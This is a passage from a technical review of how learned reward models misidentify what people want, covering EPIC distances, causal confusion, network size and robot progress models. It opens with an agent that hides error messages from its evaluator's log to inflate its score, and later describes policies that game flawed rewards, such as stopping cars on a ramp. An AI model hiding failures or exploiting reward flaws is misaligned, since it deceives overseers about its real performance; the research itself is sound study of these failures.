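One of their examples is a software agent that can hide error messages from the log that the evaluator reads. Suppose, using invented values, that a failed installation is worth −5 if the error is visible and −6 if the agent hides it, and that not trying is worth 0. An evaluator who sees no error message and thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure will value the run at −0.6. Hiding the error therefore makes the run look better than a visible failure, although it is worse. The agent gains from hiding errors unless the evaluator thinks the chance of a hidden failure is above 83%.

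Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, in which a policy looks better because the evaluator overestimates it more. The opposite problem is overjustification, in which the policy gives up true reward to correct an underestimate, for example by printing a long log to prove that an installation worked. They proved that if the evaluator's observations are deterministic and the best policy under $G_{\text{obs}}$ is not truly optimal, then that policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with an optimal policy that doesn't maximise $G_{\text{obs}}$.

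Information missing from the reward model's input needs a different remedy from information the labeller couldn't see. In Tien and colleagues' experiment, giving the reward model the food counts would let it fit the labels properly. If the labeller were watching through a camera that didn't show the food, the counts wouldn't help, because the labels would depend only on what the camera showed. Held-out accuracy could still be as high as the labellers' consistency allows, since the test labels would come from people with the same view.

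The reward model can also lack information about the labeller. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) describes the usual assumption for language models that each person's choices depend on rewards they assign internally. The reward model receives only the prompt and the answer. If experts and beginners want different answers to the same question, the labeller's expertise affects the choice but is hidden from the reward model, which may use the wording of the prompt to predict that expertise. Lang and colleagues treat this as a separate problem from theirs because here the learning algorithm lacks the information.

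A developer could in principle allow for what the labeller can't see by modelling the labeller's beliefs. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small simulated cases where ordinary reward learning led to a suboptimal policy. With the exact beliefs built into training, three of the four policies became optimal, though they attributed one of these successes to luck. In the fourth case, the agent still hid its errors, because a successful installation looks the same to the labeller whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. The comparisons therefore determine only the average value of the two outcomes, and rewards that strongly favour suppressing the messages fit the feedback as well as the true reward does.

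## Can misidentification be caught before a policy is trained?

Developers can catch some misidentified rewards before training a policy, but only if they have something other than ordinary preference data to check them against. The most direct check measures how far the learned reward is from the true reward, but the true reward is rarely available outside simulations. In Tien and colleagues' experiments, this check exposed a reward model that lacked information about food, but it also ranked a reward learned from noisy labels above a better one. Comparisons in which the usual correlations don't hold can also expose a bad reward, although offline test scores have only loosely predicted success on a real robot.

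### How EPIC compares two rewards

Two reward functions can assign very different rewards and still lead to the same behaviour. Gleave and colleagues designed a distance called Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC, that ignores such differences.

It starts by removing bonuses that can't change the best policy. Suppose that a function $\Phi$ gives every state a value, and that someone adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$. (The discount factor $\gamma$ is how much a reward keeps of its value for each step of delay.) The agent gains by moving to a state with a higher value and loses by moving back. Over a long run, these gains and losses cancel, except for an amount that depends only on the starting state. EPIC removes any bonus of this form by adjusting each reward function $R$. Let $m(x)$ be the average reward for taking a random action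 in state $x$ and landing in a random state, and let $\bar m$ be the average of $m$ over random states. The adjusted reward is

$$R_{\text{adj}}(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')-m(s)+\gamma\,m(s')-\gamma\,\bar m.$$

The next step is to choose a set of transitions (moves from one state to the next) and compute the correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted rewards over that set. Correlation ignores the scale of each reward and any constant added to it. The last step converts the correlation to a distance between 0 and 1:

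$$D=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

A distance of 0.1 means a correlation of 0.98, and a distance of 0.707 means no correlation. At a distance of 1, one reward falls whenever the other rises.

The result depends heavily on the choice of transitions. In the earlier spoon example, the learned reward was the signed offset $d$ from the mouth and the true reward was $-|d|$. Both depend only on the spoon's position, so the adjustment turns each into $\gamma$ times the difference between the reward at the next position and its average. Suppose the next position is equally often 1, 2 or 3 units from the mouth, on either side.

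| Share of transitions that end behind the head | Correlation | EPIC distance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1% | 0.88 | 0.24 |
| 10% | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| 50% | 0.00 | 0.71 |
| 100% | −1.00 | 1.00 |

Every row compares the same two reward functions. When the data don't cover the region behind the head, neither EPIC nor held-out accuracy shows a difference between them.

### How much does a small distance guarantee?

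In Gleave and colleagues' maze task, EPIC distance predicted the results of policy training fairly well. A reward learned from preferences was 0.06 to 0.10 from the true reward, and its policy earned −5.6, compared with −5.2 for a policy trained on the true reward. Two rewards learned from demonstrations were 0.40 to 0.93 from the true reward, and their policies earned −27 and −31.

They also built a reward function, Mirage, to make the measure fail. It matches the true reward everywhere except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it gives a higher reward than the goal. Its distance from the true reward was 0.017 on transitions from a random policy and 0.00005 on transitions from an expert, but a policy trained on it scored −30.4. Mixing expert and random behaviour raised the distance to 0.397, because the mixed policy often got around the wall and then strayed from the goal. Tien and colleagues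 mixed expert and random actions similarly, but their data still contained little behaviour behind the patient's head. Mixing therefore helps only if the resulting behaviour reaches the place where the reward is wrong.

Gleave and colleagues proved a limit on how much true return an agent can lose by following the best policy for the learned reward:

$$\text{loss}\le\frac{16K\lVert R\rVert}{1-\gamma}\,D,$$

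where $\lVert R\rVert$ is the overall size of the true reward. $K$ plays the same role as the ratio $C$ in the earlier bound, and is large when the policies often visit transitions that are rare in the chosen set. This limit is loose. Under the same assumptions, the returns of the two policies can never differ by more than $2K\lVert R\rVert/(1-\gamma)$, so the theorem adds information only when the distance is below 0.125. All the distances between true and learned rewards that Tien and colleagues report are above that.

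In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) considered the loss between any two policies, not just the best ones. They proved that the EPIC distance gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on the worst-case loss in this setting. Their alternative distances give both bounds, but computing them requires knowing or estimating how the environment responds to actions.

EPIC can also misjudge learned rewards because its first step combines states at random, which can produce impossible moves. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot teleporting across a room. A learned reward's value for such a move is arbitrary because nothing like it appeared in training. In the paper's version of Reacher, an arm-reaching task, a reward learned from preferences was slightly closer to the true reward by EPIC distance than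 one trained directly on reward values (0.165 and 0.182). But the policy trained on the preference-based reward earned 33, while the policy trained on the other reward earned 82.

When Wulfe and colleagues restricted the calculation to moves that the simulator allows, the two rewards were in the correct order, with a distance of 0.064 for the reward learned from preferences and 0.050 for the other. But a distance of 0.064 corresponds to a correlation of 0.99, and the policy still lost more than half its return, so a near-perfect correlation on familiar transitions does not guarantee a good policy.

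Sampling is also a problem because EPIC's averages can include many transitions for which there are no reliable rewards. For example, a grid of 100 squares has 10,000 ordered pairs of squares, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 different moves, as Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) point out in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*.

### Noisy labels and hidden food

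Tien and colleagues measured EPIC distances in the Feeding task, first on the preference data and then on the states a trained policy visited. The table also lists the correlation each distance implies.

| Experiment | Learned reward | Preference data | Policy's states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label noise | Clean labels | 0.165 (ρ = 0.95) | 0.130 (ρ = 0.97) |
| Label noise | Noisy labels | 0.136 (ρ = 0.96) | 0.164 (ρ = 0.95) |
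| Hidden food | All causal inputs | 0.165 (ρ = 0.95) | 0.309 (ρ = 0.81) |
| Hidden food | No food information | 0.684 (ρ = 0.06) | 0.699 (ρ = 0.02) |

In the noise experiment, the order reverses between the two columns. Tien and colleagues conclude that the reward learned from noisy labels resembles the true reward on familiar behaviour but fails to generalise. The poor policy trained on that reward fits this conclusion, but the distances are weak evidence for it. All four correlations are about 0.95, and the distances are averages over three seeds with no measure of how much the seeds differed.

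The choice of policy states seems to matter more than the label noise. The reward with clean labels and the reward with all causal inputs have the same distance on the preference data, 0.165, and are probably the same reward. On policy states, that reward's distance is 0.130 in one experiment and 0.309 in the other, perhaps because the states came from different policies. This gap is about five times as large as the gap between clean and noisy labels. In any case, a developer who used distance on the preference data to choose between the clean and noisy rewards would have been misled, because the noisy one scored better.

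Hiding information about the food had a much larger effect, leaving the learned reward almost uncorrelated with the true one, even on the preference data. A developer with access to the true reward could have seen this before training any policy. The correlation compares individual steps, so it doesn't show that the reward was equally bad at ranking whole runs. The true reward probably jumps at the few steps where food reaches the mouth or falls, and a model without food information can't predict those jumps.

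### Checks that don't need the true reward

EPIC's main limitation is that it needs the true reward for comparison, and people usually learn a reward because they can't write the true one down. Michaud and colleagues note that EPIC alone is therefore of little use for evaluating learned rewards outside benchmarks.

Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing learned rewards with each other. If several methods or datasets lead to similar rewards, those rewards are more likely to be right. Like an ensemble, this comparison fails if all the models share a mistake. But it would have worked in the hidden food case, where the rewards learned with and without food information were 0.685 apart on the preference data. A developer could have measured that distance without the true reward. Such a gap shows that the extra inputs matter, but not which reward is better.

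A developer can also score invented inputs with the reward model. Michaud and colleagues did this with pictures of a grid world, using saliency maps to choose what to test. In the Feeding task, a developer could take a recorded state, move the spoon behind the head, change the related inputs to match, and see whether the reward goes up. This requires no new runs or policy training, but someone has to think of the right input to change.

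Checking a reward model before training a policy can also raise false alarms. Michaud and colleagues found that a reward model for the video game Seaquest relied mainly on the on-screen score. Removing the score made its rewards much noisier, but a policy trained on them still did about as well as one trained on the true reward.

### Measuring how far the policy has moved

The KL estimates in earlier sections come from a different kind of check, the classifier that distinguishes the policy's steps from those in the preference data. Tien and colleagues trained it on steps from 50 runs from each source.

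If $p$ is the distribution of steps in the preference data and $q$ is the policy's, an ideal classifier's log-odds for the policy are $\ell(s,a)=\ln\left(q(s,a)/p(s,a)\right)$. The symmetric KL divergence is then the difference between two averages:

$$D_{KL}(q\,\|\,p)+D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\mathbb{E}_q[\ell]-\mathbb{E}_p[\ell].$$

The table shows what happened to this estimate when the researchers changed the reward model's inputs or labels.

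| Task | Change | KL before | KL after | Effect on policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding | Hide the food | 4.7 | 45.7 | Much worse |
| Itch Scratching | Remove the "scratched" indicator | 8.6 | 15.6 | Much worse |
| Feeding, with distractors | Add label noise | 4.7 | 13.2 | Worse |
| Feeding | Remove distractors | 4.7 | 7.0 | No improvement |
| Reacher, 52,326 comparisons | Add label noise | 7.4 | 6.7 | Worse |

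Hiding the food is the clearest case, but its estimate of 45.7 needs careful interpretation. An estimate of 4.7 corresponds to average odds of about 11 to 1 in favour of the right source. An estimate of 45.7 corresponds to odds of more than 8 billion to 1, which a sample of about 10,000 steps from each source can't establish. The estimate shows that the classifier could separate the two sources almost perfectly, but its exact size mostly reflects how confident the classifier was.

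The last two rows show the opposite pattern. This can happen because the estimate doesn't distinguish good new behaviour from bad. Most of the preference runs contain random actions, so a policy that performs the task perfectly would also be easy to tell apart from them.

The estimate doesn't require the true reward or new labels, but it does need runs from the trained policy, so it can serve as a warning only after training, before deployment.

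### Which offline scores predict success?

Testing a reward model on pairs that break the usual correlation can clearly reveal misidentification before a policy is trained. Accuracy on ordinary held-out pairs gives little warning. In one of Hwang and colleagues' cube tasks, a reward model trained on images ranked every ordinary held-out pair correctly. When the researchers swapped the colours of the large and small cubes, its accuracy fell to 5.3%, far below chance, so the model had evidently learned to prefer a colour.

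Hwang and colleagues also checked whether such scores predict how well policies do. They compared four reward models on a simulated robot task that none of them had trained on, and found a correlation of 0.924 between reward accuracy and policy success. The average rank correlation was 0.933. Both values are high, but they come from only four models. If the 0.924 comes from the four models' averages, a correlation at least this strong would occur about 8% of the time with no real relationship. Two of the models also have accuracies of about 55%, while the other two have 63% and 66%, so the correlation may mostly reflect the difference between these two groups.

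Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj (2026), in *The Right Kind of Wrong*, found a much weaker relationship between offline scores and success after reinforcement learning on a real robot arm, across 15 combinations of reward model and task. Success had a correlation of 0.40 with how well the reward model ranked runs in the same order as human scores, and 0.24 with how well it told successes from failures. Neither correlation is statistically significant. The offline scores identified one clearly broken reward but didn't reliably rank the rest.

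Several differences between the two studies could explain this:

- **Test data.** Hwang and colleagues' test pairs came from the same collection process as the fixed data on which they trained the policies. The robot study tested its reward models on runs from two other policies, while the policy in training explored and produced behaviour of its own.
- **Range of quality.** Thiruvenkadam and colleagues chose the version of each adapted reward model that scored best offline. This left fewer bad models in the comparison, which tends to lower a correlation.
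- **Other feedback.** They also combined the learned reward with a person's judgement of whether each attempt had succeeded, so a policy could improve even if the learned reward was mediocre.
- **Measurement error.** Each success rate came from 20 trials. A true rate of 50% would typically come out about 11 percentage points too high or too low.

With 15 combinations, a measured correlation of 0.40 is compatible with a true value from about −0.14 to 0.76. The range for four models is wider, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. The source of the test data is probably the most important of these differences, because a reward model's errors matter only in the states the policy visits during training. Evaluating the same robot reward models on runs from the policy being trained would test this.

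Offline scores may not be useful even when the policy is also trained on fixed data. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compared reward-learning methods on 12 such tasks. The methods differed markedly in how much probability their reward models assigned to the preference labels, but the resulting policies performed about equally well.

The score may be part of the reason. Doubling every reward changes the Bradley–Terry probabilities, and therefore the score, but not which policy is best. The datasets may also have mattered. If most of the recorded behaviour is good, a policy that stays close to it can do well even with a poor reward. Hwang and colleagues used data of such mixed quality that simple imitation would have failed, so their policies depended more on the reward model's ability to tell good behaviour from bad.

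## Do larger reward networks misidentify less?

Larger reward networks improved the policy in some of Tien and colleagues' experiments and made it worse in others. In Feeding, with the largest dataset, the policy improved steadily as the reward network grew. In Reacher, the arm-reaching task, it improved at first, then became worse than with the smallest network. With small datasets, larger networks generally did worse. A larger network can compute more functions, but it can learn the right one only if the comparisons favour it.

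### Results for different sizes

The smallest network, also used in the main experiments, had two hidden layers of 128 and 64 units. The largest had four hidden layers of 256 units each. With Reacher's 13 inputs, these networks have about 10,000 and 200,000 weights, respectively. The researchers tuned the training settings for each combination of network and dataset, so poor settings are unlikely to explain the mixed results.

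In Feeding, one fully informed reward model led to 60% success and another to 97%. Network size may explain the difference, in which case the gain from a larger network was large. Larger networks didn't help in Itch Scratching.

The poor results with small datasets are less surprising. The 780 comparisons in the smallest dataset rank only 40 runs, which gives at most about 159 bits. A network with 200,000 weights can fit that ranking in many ways. Tien and colleagues found that validation accuracy tended to agree with the policies' performance when datasets were small, which suggests ordinary overfitting rather than misidentification.

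### Closer on the data, further away on the policy's states

Tien and colleagues also measured how far two of the learned rewards were from the true reward, using EPIC distance (0 for equivalent rewards, 1 for opposite ones). They don't say which task or dataset the learned rewards came from.

| Hidden layers | Preference data | Policy's states |
|---|---|---|
| 128, 64 | 0.233 (ρ = 0.89) | 0.598 (ρ = 0.28) |
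| 256, 256, 256 | 0.210 (ρ = 0.91) | 0.707 (ρ = 0.00) |

The larger network was slightly closer to the true reward on the preference data but further from it on the states that policies visited. Tien and colleagues conclude that extra capacity helps a network match the true reward on familiar states but makes it generalise worse to new ones.

Four numbers are weak evidence for that conclusion. The difference on the preference data is small, and the difference on policy states may partly reflect the states themselves. If a policy keeps a robot nearly still, the true reward hardly changes from step to step, so small errors in the learned reward can remove most of the correlation. Two policies that behave differently could therefore give different distances even for equally good rewards. The smaller network's correlation of 0.28 is also poor, so neither reward was reliable on those states.

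The researchers also used a classifier to estimate the KL divergence between the preference data and the policy's behaviour. The estimates appear to cover the smallest and largest datasets. For example, the 4.7 for Feeding is also the value for the reward model that led to 97% success, and that model is unlikely to have been trained on only 780 comparisons.

| Task | Probable number of comparisons | 128, 64 | Three layers of 256 | Four layers of 256 |
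|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 780 | 64.2 | 57.7 | – |
| Reacher | 52,326 | – | 22.2 | 88.9 |
| Feeding | 780 | 25.4 | 32.8 | – |
| Feeding | 52,326 | – | 4.7 | 9.9 |

The estimate rose with network size in three rows and fell in one, but most of these values are too high to compare. The classifier had 2,500 steps from each source in Reacher and 10,000 in Feeding, too few to support estimates much above 16 and 18, respectively. As with the 45.7 for hidden food, higher values mean only that the classifier could separate the two sources almost perfectly.

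Only the last row is below these limits. In that row, the estimate doubled as the network grew, but this was also the only case in which performance improved steadily, so the larger shift from the data evidently did no harm.

### Why size could help or hurt

A network that is too small to compute the true reward can't learn it, however good the data. The smallest network was large enough for Reacher. The arm moves in a plane, and 16 ReLU units are enough to compute the distance from fingertip to target to within 1%. If $p$ is the offset between them and $u_1,\dots,u_{16}$ are directions evenly spaced around a circle, then

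$$\lVert p\rVert\approx 0.197\sum_{k=1}^{16}\max(0,\;p\cdot u_k).$$

The smallest network has 128 units in its first layer alone, which leaves plenty to represent the torque penalty. Extra size isn't necessary to represent this reward, but it may still make a good solution easier to find in training. The true reward in Feeding is more complicated, which may be why a larger network helped there.

A larger network is risky because it can represent more functions that fit the same comparisons. Suppose the learned reward's error depends only on a joint's speed and stays between −0.1 and 0.1 in the data, where speeds range from 0 to 2. If the error is a straight line, it can rise by at most 0.1 per unit of speed, so it can't exceed 9.9 at a speed of 100. If the network can bend the line at a speed of 2, the error can be zero throughout the data and rise arbitrarily steeply at higher speeds.

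One bend is enough to remove the limit, so adding more units can't make the worst case worse. It can only change which of the possible functions training tends to find. Which one it finds can be somewhat arbitrary even among networks of the same size. In *Reward Model Underspecification in Language Model Alignment*, Eisenstein et al. (2023) found that reward models that performed similarly on familiar data could give very different rewards to a policy's outputs. The random seed used to pretrain the reward models heavily influenced the policies trained with them.

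Very small models can also misidentify the reward. In an early version of their paper, Tien and colleagues trained linear reward models, which have no hidden layers, on a mix of hand-picked and raw inputs. In Feeding, the model gave a large weight to the force of the spoon on the person, probably because successful runs touched the person's mouth while most failed runs dropped the food without touching anyone. The robot trained on this reward pressed the spoon against the person's head and body. In Itch Scratching, a similar weight on the tool's total force led the robot to press the tool against its own base.

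### How the claim about size weakened

The early version also compared reward models of different sizes, from a linear model to a network with two layers of 256 units, each trained on 2,000 comparisons. When the inputs included ten raw features, success tended to decline as the models grew. Reward models given only a few hand-picked inputs, such as the distance to the mouth and the amount of food in it, did better.

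The choice of comparisons may have contributed to this decline. The researchers discarded pairs of runs within 60 places of each other in the ranking because they expected clear differences to be easier to learn from. But close pairs are the most likely to reveal a small weight on a distractor. Without them, the training data contained little evidence to correct a larger network that used the raw inputs wrongly.

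In a 2022 workshop abstract, Tien and colleagues called preference learning "highly sensitive and non-robust to spurious features and increasing model capacity". In the October 2022 abstract, they still listed model capacity among the factors that make misidentification worse. The abstract of the final 2023 version lists distractors, noisy labels and partial observability, but not capacity. In the paper itself, they say only that a larger reward model doesn't necessarily lead to a better policy.

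The weaker claim fits the results better, because the Feeding results with the largest dataset contradict a general rule that larger reward models do worse. The final paper is therefore weak evidence that larger reward models are more prone to causal confusion.

The final experiments are also weak evidence for any trend at much larger sizes. Their networks differed in size by a factor of about 20, and all learned from scratch, using at most 324 runs and a few dozen hand-chosen inputs. The experiments do show that a network can become 20 times larger without making up for behaviour missing from its data. But reward models with billions of weights usually start from a model trained on a vast amount of other data. Such a model might already represent that a spoon behind someone's head can't feed them, which a small network trained from scratch could learn only from the comparisons.

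### Larger policies are a separate problem

A reward model's size affects what reward it learns, while a policy's size affects how well it can exploit that reward. Tien and colleagues' capacity experiments followed earlier work on policy size. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote flawed reward functions by hand, kept each one fixed and trained policies of different sizes on it. The largest policies had 100 to 10,000 times as many weights as the smallest, depending on the task.

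Pan and colleagues tested nine flawed rewards in simulations of traffic, pandemic response, blood glucose control and the video game Riverraid. For five of the nine, larger policies earned less true reward. In four of those five, the drop was abrupt because policies above a certain size behaved differently. The researchers call this abrupt change a phase transition.

One of the traffic tasks shows how this happens. The reward was average speed and the real aim was short commutes, as in Laidlaw and colleagues' traffic simulator. The policy controlled cars joining a busy highway from a ramp. Smaller policies merged and slowed the other traffic a little. Larger policies stopped their cars on the ramp so that the many cars on the highway didn't have to slow down. This raised the average speed but lengthened the average commute, because the cars on the ramp were stuck.

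Larger policies did no such harm in a version of Riverraid that rewarded a plane for staying alive and not shooting. The true reward was the game score. Larger policies flew better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, which earned points. The reward was flawed, but flying well was a good way to earn it. (Some of the policies did find a bug that kept the plane at the start of the level, where it was safe.)

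A policy can also become stronger without becoming larger. Pan and colleagues trained policies for longer on another Riverraid reward, which penalised jerky movement too little. The true reward rose and then fell, though larger policies had caused no such drop with this reward. In a traffic task, more precise control of the cars left the flawed reward about the same but lowered the true one.

These results make it risky to judge a reward by how a weak policy behaves. The flawed and true rewards were positively correlated in most of the tasks, and smaller policies often did reasonably well, so there was little warning before an abrupt drop. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted smaller policy. They tested three detectors on five tasks, and each detector had at least one task where it ranked a bad policy as more suspicious than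 an acceptable one less than 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The same risk applies to learned rewards. In Bakshi and Bose's drawer task, searching harder under the same learned reward turned success into failure. Similarly, a reward that led to a good policy after the million training steps used by Tien and colleagues might still fail with a stronger policy or longer training.

The results for policy size are different in language models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human labellers. They trained other reward models on its labels, then measured the gold score as policies optimised the learned rewards. The relationship between optimisation and gold score changed smoothly with the size of the learned reward model, but depended only weakly on the size of the policy. Larger policies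 did better overall but gained less from optimisation.

This doesn't necessarily conflict with Pan and colleagues' results. Their smallest policies may have been too weak to find the harmful strategy, whereas even a small pretrained language model can produce a wide range of answers, including some that a reward model overrates.

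## Do large pretrained reward models make the same mistake?

Large pretrained reward models make the same kind of mistake. Language reward models give credit for confident wording and agreeing with the user. Robot reward models with billions of weights give credit for the passage of time, a moving cup or opening the wrong drawer. On a real robot, training on one such reward cut a policy's success at stacking cups from 45% to 5%. Pretraining seems to make the mistakes easier to correct, since a few failed runs per task were enough to produce rewards that trained better policies.

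### Time as a stand-in for progress

The small networks in Tien and colleagues' experiments received a few dozen numbers from a simulator. A reward model for real robots usually has to work from video, so developers often start from a vision-language model, a network pretrained on large collections of images and text. In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) further trained one with 4 billion weights on more than a million videos of people and of 21 kinds of robot.

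The resulting model, Robometer, receives an instruction and a video. It has three outputs, each with its own term in the training loss:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{pref}}+\mathcal L_{\text{prog}}+\mathcal L_{\text{succ}}.$$

The preference output compares two videos and predicts which one follows the instruction better. The progress output gives each frame a number from 0 to 1, and the success output gives the probability that the task is complete. Comparisons let the developers use failed runs, whose correct progress values are unknown. For a successful run of $T$ frames, the progress target at frame $t$ is the share of the time that has passed, $p_t=t/T$.

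Policies train on the progress and success outputs because the preference output needs a second video. The preference comparisons therefore affect the reward only through the layers the three outputs share, whereas in a Bradley–Terry model they determine the reward directly.

*Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that many robot reward models are trained on the assumption that later moments in a successful run are closer to completion. If a robot takes ten seconds to carry a cup to a shelf, the training target after six seconds is 0.6. A reward model that estimates how long the robot has been working fits this target as well as one that uses the cup's position.

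The two models' predictions differ if the cup slips at that moment and falls back onto the table. The model that follows time might go from 0.6 to 0.7 over the next second, while the one that follows the cup might drop to 0.2. If the policy's reward is the change in predicted progress, dropping the cup earns +0.1 from the first model and −0.4 from the second. Successful demonstrations contain few such accidents, so the two models make similar predictions on most of that data.

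To discourage shortcuts of this kind, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues played parts of successful videos backwards with falling progress targets, and paired videos with the wrong instruction and a target of zero. They also sampled the same number of frames from every video so that the model couldn't use length as a sign of quality. But a reversed video shows a robot carrying the cup neatly back to the table, which isn't how robots usually lose progress.

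Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, measured how closely the scores from large pretrained reward models follow elapsed time. They labelled 1,117 videos of real robots with how much of the task was complete at each moment, lowering the label whenever the robot undid its work. They tested 27 models, some built for robots and some general-purpose. The scores from nearly two thirds of the models followed elapsed time more closely than the state of the task on most of the runs where progress reversed or the task ended unfinished.

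A common test of progress models hides this problem. It measures how well predicted progress correlates with elapsed time in successful runs, so a control that uses only elapsed time gets a perfect score of 1. Robometer scored 0.83, but it detected only 26% of the one-second steps in which progress fell, and 18% of the falls it predicted were real. Random guesses would have been right about 10% of the time. Robometer's predictions didn't depend on elapsed time alone, since it detected more than half of the cases in which a robot lost something it had already achieved.

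### Labelling the setbacks

Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Event2Reward*, trained a reward model on the events that time labels get wrong. They started from about 100,000 recordings of real robots. The general-purpose AI model GPT-5.6 Sol and human annotators independently marked where progress stalled, reversed or recovered. If a robot dropped a cup, for example, they only had to mark that progress had fallen, not decide how much remained.

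For a setback followed by a recovery, the loss at each moment $t$ during the setback is

$$\ell(t)=\max\left(0,\;p_t-\min(p_{\text{before}},p_{\text{after}})+m\right)^2,$$

where $p_t$ is the predicted progress, $p_{\text{before}}$ and $p_{\text{after}}$ are the predictions before the setback and after the recovery, and $m$ is a margin. Suppose the predictions are 0.60 before the drop, 0.65 during it and 0.70 after the recovery, with a margin of 0.1. The loss is then $0.15^2$, or 0.0225, and it disappears once the prediction during the drop falls to 0.50.

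To isolate the effect of these labels, Nie and colleagues started from one reward model trained only on time labels. They continued its training in several ways, then used each resulting model to train policies in four simulated tasks. The table shows the policies' success rate averaged over their training.

| Labels used in continued training | Average success |
|---|---|
| Time | 19.6% |
| Time and comparisons of whole runs | 19.4% |
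| Time and labelled events | 36.7% |
| Time, with the event runs included but their loss switched off | 19.1% |

The comparisons and the event labels came from the same pool of extra runs, so the difference lies in what the labels contain. A comparison records which of two runs was better, but not when the worse one went wrong. A run may fail despite a lot of real progress or succeed despite a drop.

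The correction was only partial. In 46 test runs where the robot lost progress and never regained it, the model's predictions satisfied the labelled relations 54% of the time, up from 42% with time labels alone. Event labels also couldn't fully replace time labels. A model that continued training on events alone satisfied more of the relations (59%), but its predictions barely varied within a run, so they gave the policy almost no reward to learn from.

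These experiments don't show misidentification in the strict sense. The policies also received the simulator's own reward for success, and the learned reward was a bonus equal to the change in predicted progress. EPIC removes this kind of bonus because it can't change which policy is best. If a policy were trained on predicted progress alone, errors in the predictions could change which policy is best.

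Even so, bad progress estimates can lower a policy's success rate within a limited training budget. Nie and colleagues compared rewards across 40 simulated tasks in four groups. Policies succeeded 44% of the time with the success reward alone. Adding Robometer's predictions raised this to 48%, and adding Event2Reward's instead raised it to 63%. But Robometer's predictions lowered success in two of the groups, in one of them from 66% to 56%. Event2Reward also used a newer base model and different pretraining data, so this comparison is weaker evidence for event labels than the one in the table.

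After 30 minutes of training, policies that used Event2Reward succeeded in 60% of attempts at three precise insertion tasks on real robots, compared with 38% for policies that used Robometer. The gap was smaller on three easier tasks (90% versus 82%).

### Adding failures on a real robot

Thiruvenkadam and colleagues asked which kind of failure data is worth collecting for a reward model. They used the 4-billion-parameter Robometer and five tabletop tasks, and collected failures from four sources.

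| Source | How they produced the failures | Runs per task |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-guided robot | An operator moved the arm through a failure, then the robot replayed it on camera | 5 |
| Policy runs | The robot attempted the task with an existing policy | About 20 |
| Human video | A person deliberately failed at the task by hand | 20 |
| Simulation | A program disturbed a successful run in a copy of the real scene | 30 |

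Each set included at least one success, apart from the policy runs, whose mix of successes and failures was not controlled. People scored each real run from 0 to 1 by how much of the task it completed, and the simulator scored the simulated runs. The researchers then adapted a separate copy of Robometer to each source using LoRA, which trains small additions to a network without changing its original weights.

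They tested the rewards on a real robot arm with $\pi_0$, a general-purpose robot policy. The training method kept the policy's weights fixed and learned which random noise to feed into it, since different noise leads to different actions. The reward combined Robometer's predicted progress with a person's signal that the attempt had succeeded or failed. The three training tasks were removing a lid from a pot, pouring out a cup and stacking cups.

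With the unadapted Robometer, the trained policies succeeded in 80%, 35% and 5% of attempts respectively, an average of 40%. The original policy had stacked the cups in 45% of attempts, so training made it much worse, even though a person was correctly reporting success and failure.

Robometer's scores suggest why. In one failed pour, the cup's motion alone raised predicted progress to 0.77, while a person scored the run 0.4. In the stacking task, some cups were already stacked at the start, and Robometer predicted progress of about 0.5 before any cup had moved. Moving cups and stacked cups usually accompany success at these tasks, but neither means that the robot has finished.

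A constant score of 0.5 would give the policy no direction, but it wouldn't by itself make the policy worse. Perhaps moving the cups lowered the score, so training discouraged moving them. Scoring the original and trained policies with the learned reward would help check this.

Success fell from 9 of 20 trials (45%) to 1 of 20 (5%), a drop that chance variation between trials would rarely produce (p = 0.008). However, the 20 trials test only one trained policy, and another training run might have gone differently.

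All four adapted rewards did better on average, with success rates between 60% and 73.3%. The hand-guided failures gave the best result, but the sources that took less work to collect came close. Part of the gain came from not making cup stacking worse. A reward that left cup stacking at 45%, with results on the other tasks unchanged, would have raised the average from 40% to 53%.

Adding more failures sometimes made the reward model worse. Measured by offline scores, ten policy runs per task were as useful as five hand-guided ones, but with twenty the reward model became worse than the unadapted one. Simulated failures helped up to ten per task and hurt performance at 25 to 30. Larger datasets also meant longer training, so either the extra failures or the extra training could have caused the decline.

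Causal confusion may be another reason. The simulated set contained 29 failures and one success per task, while the shared set of successful demonstrations came from the real robot. A reward model could therefore learn to predict failure from simulated graphics, which wouldn't help it judge real videos. Nobody has tested this inference. It fits the finding that ten simulated runs per task helped with realistic graphics and did harm with plain ones, but it can't explain why twenty policy runs also did harm, since those came from the real robot.

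### The right action on the wrong object

The policies in *CriticHack* that went for the wrong object made a more specific error. Their task was to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already slightly open. Before training, the policy opened the middle drawer in 17% of simulated attempts, and in 14% it opened the upper drawer further instead. The table shows how training changed these rates, in percentage points.

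| Reward used for training | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B, another robot reward model | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The policy trained on the true reward learned the task without learning to open the wrong drawer, so the learned rewards caused the difference. The effect also appeared on a physical robot, where wrong-drawer failures rose from 8% to 24% of attempts after training in simulation on Robometer's reward, but only to 10% after training on the true reward.

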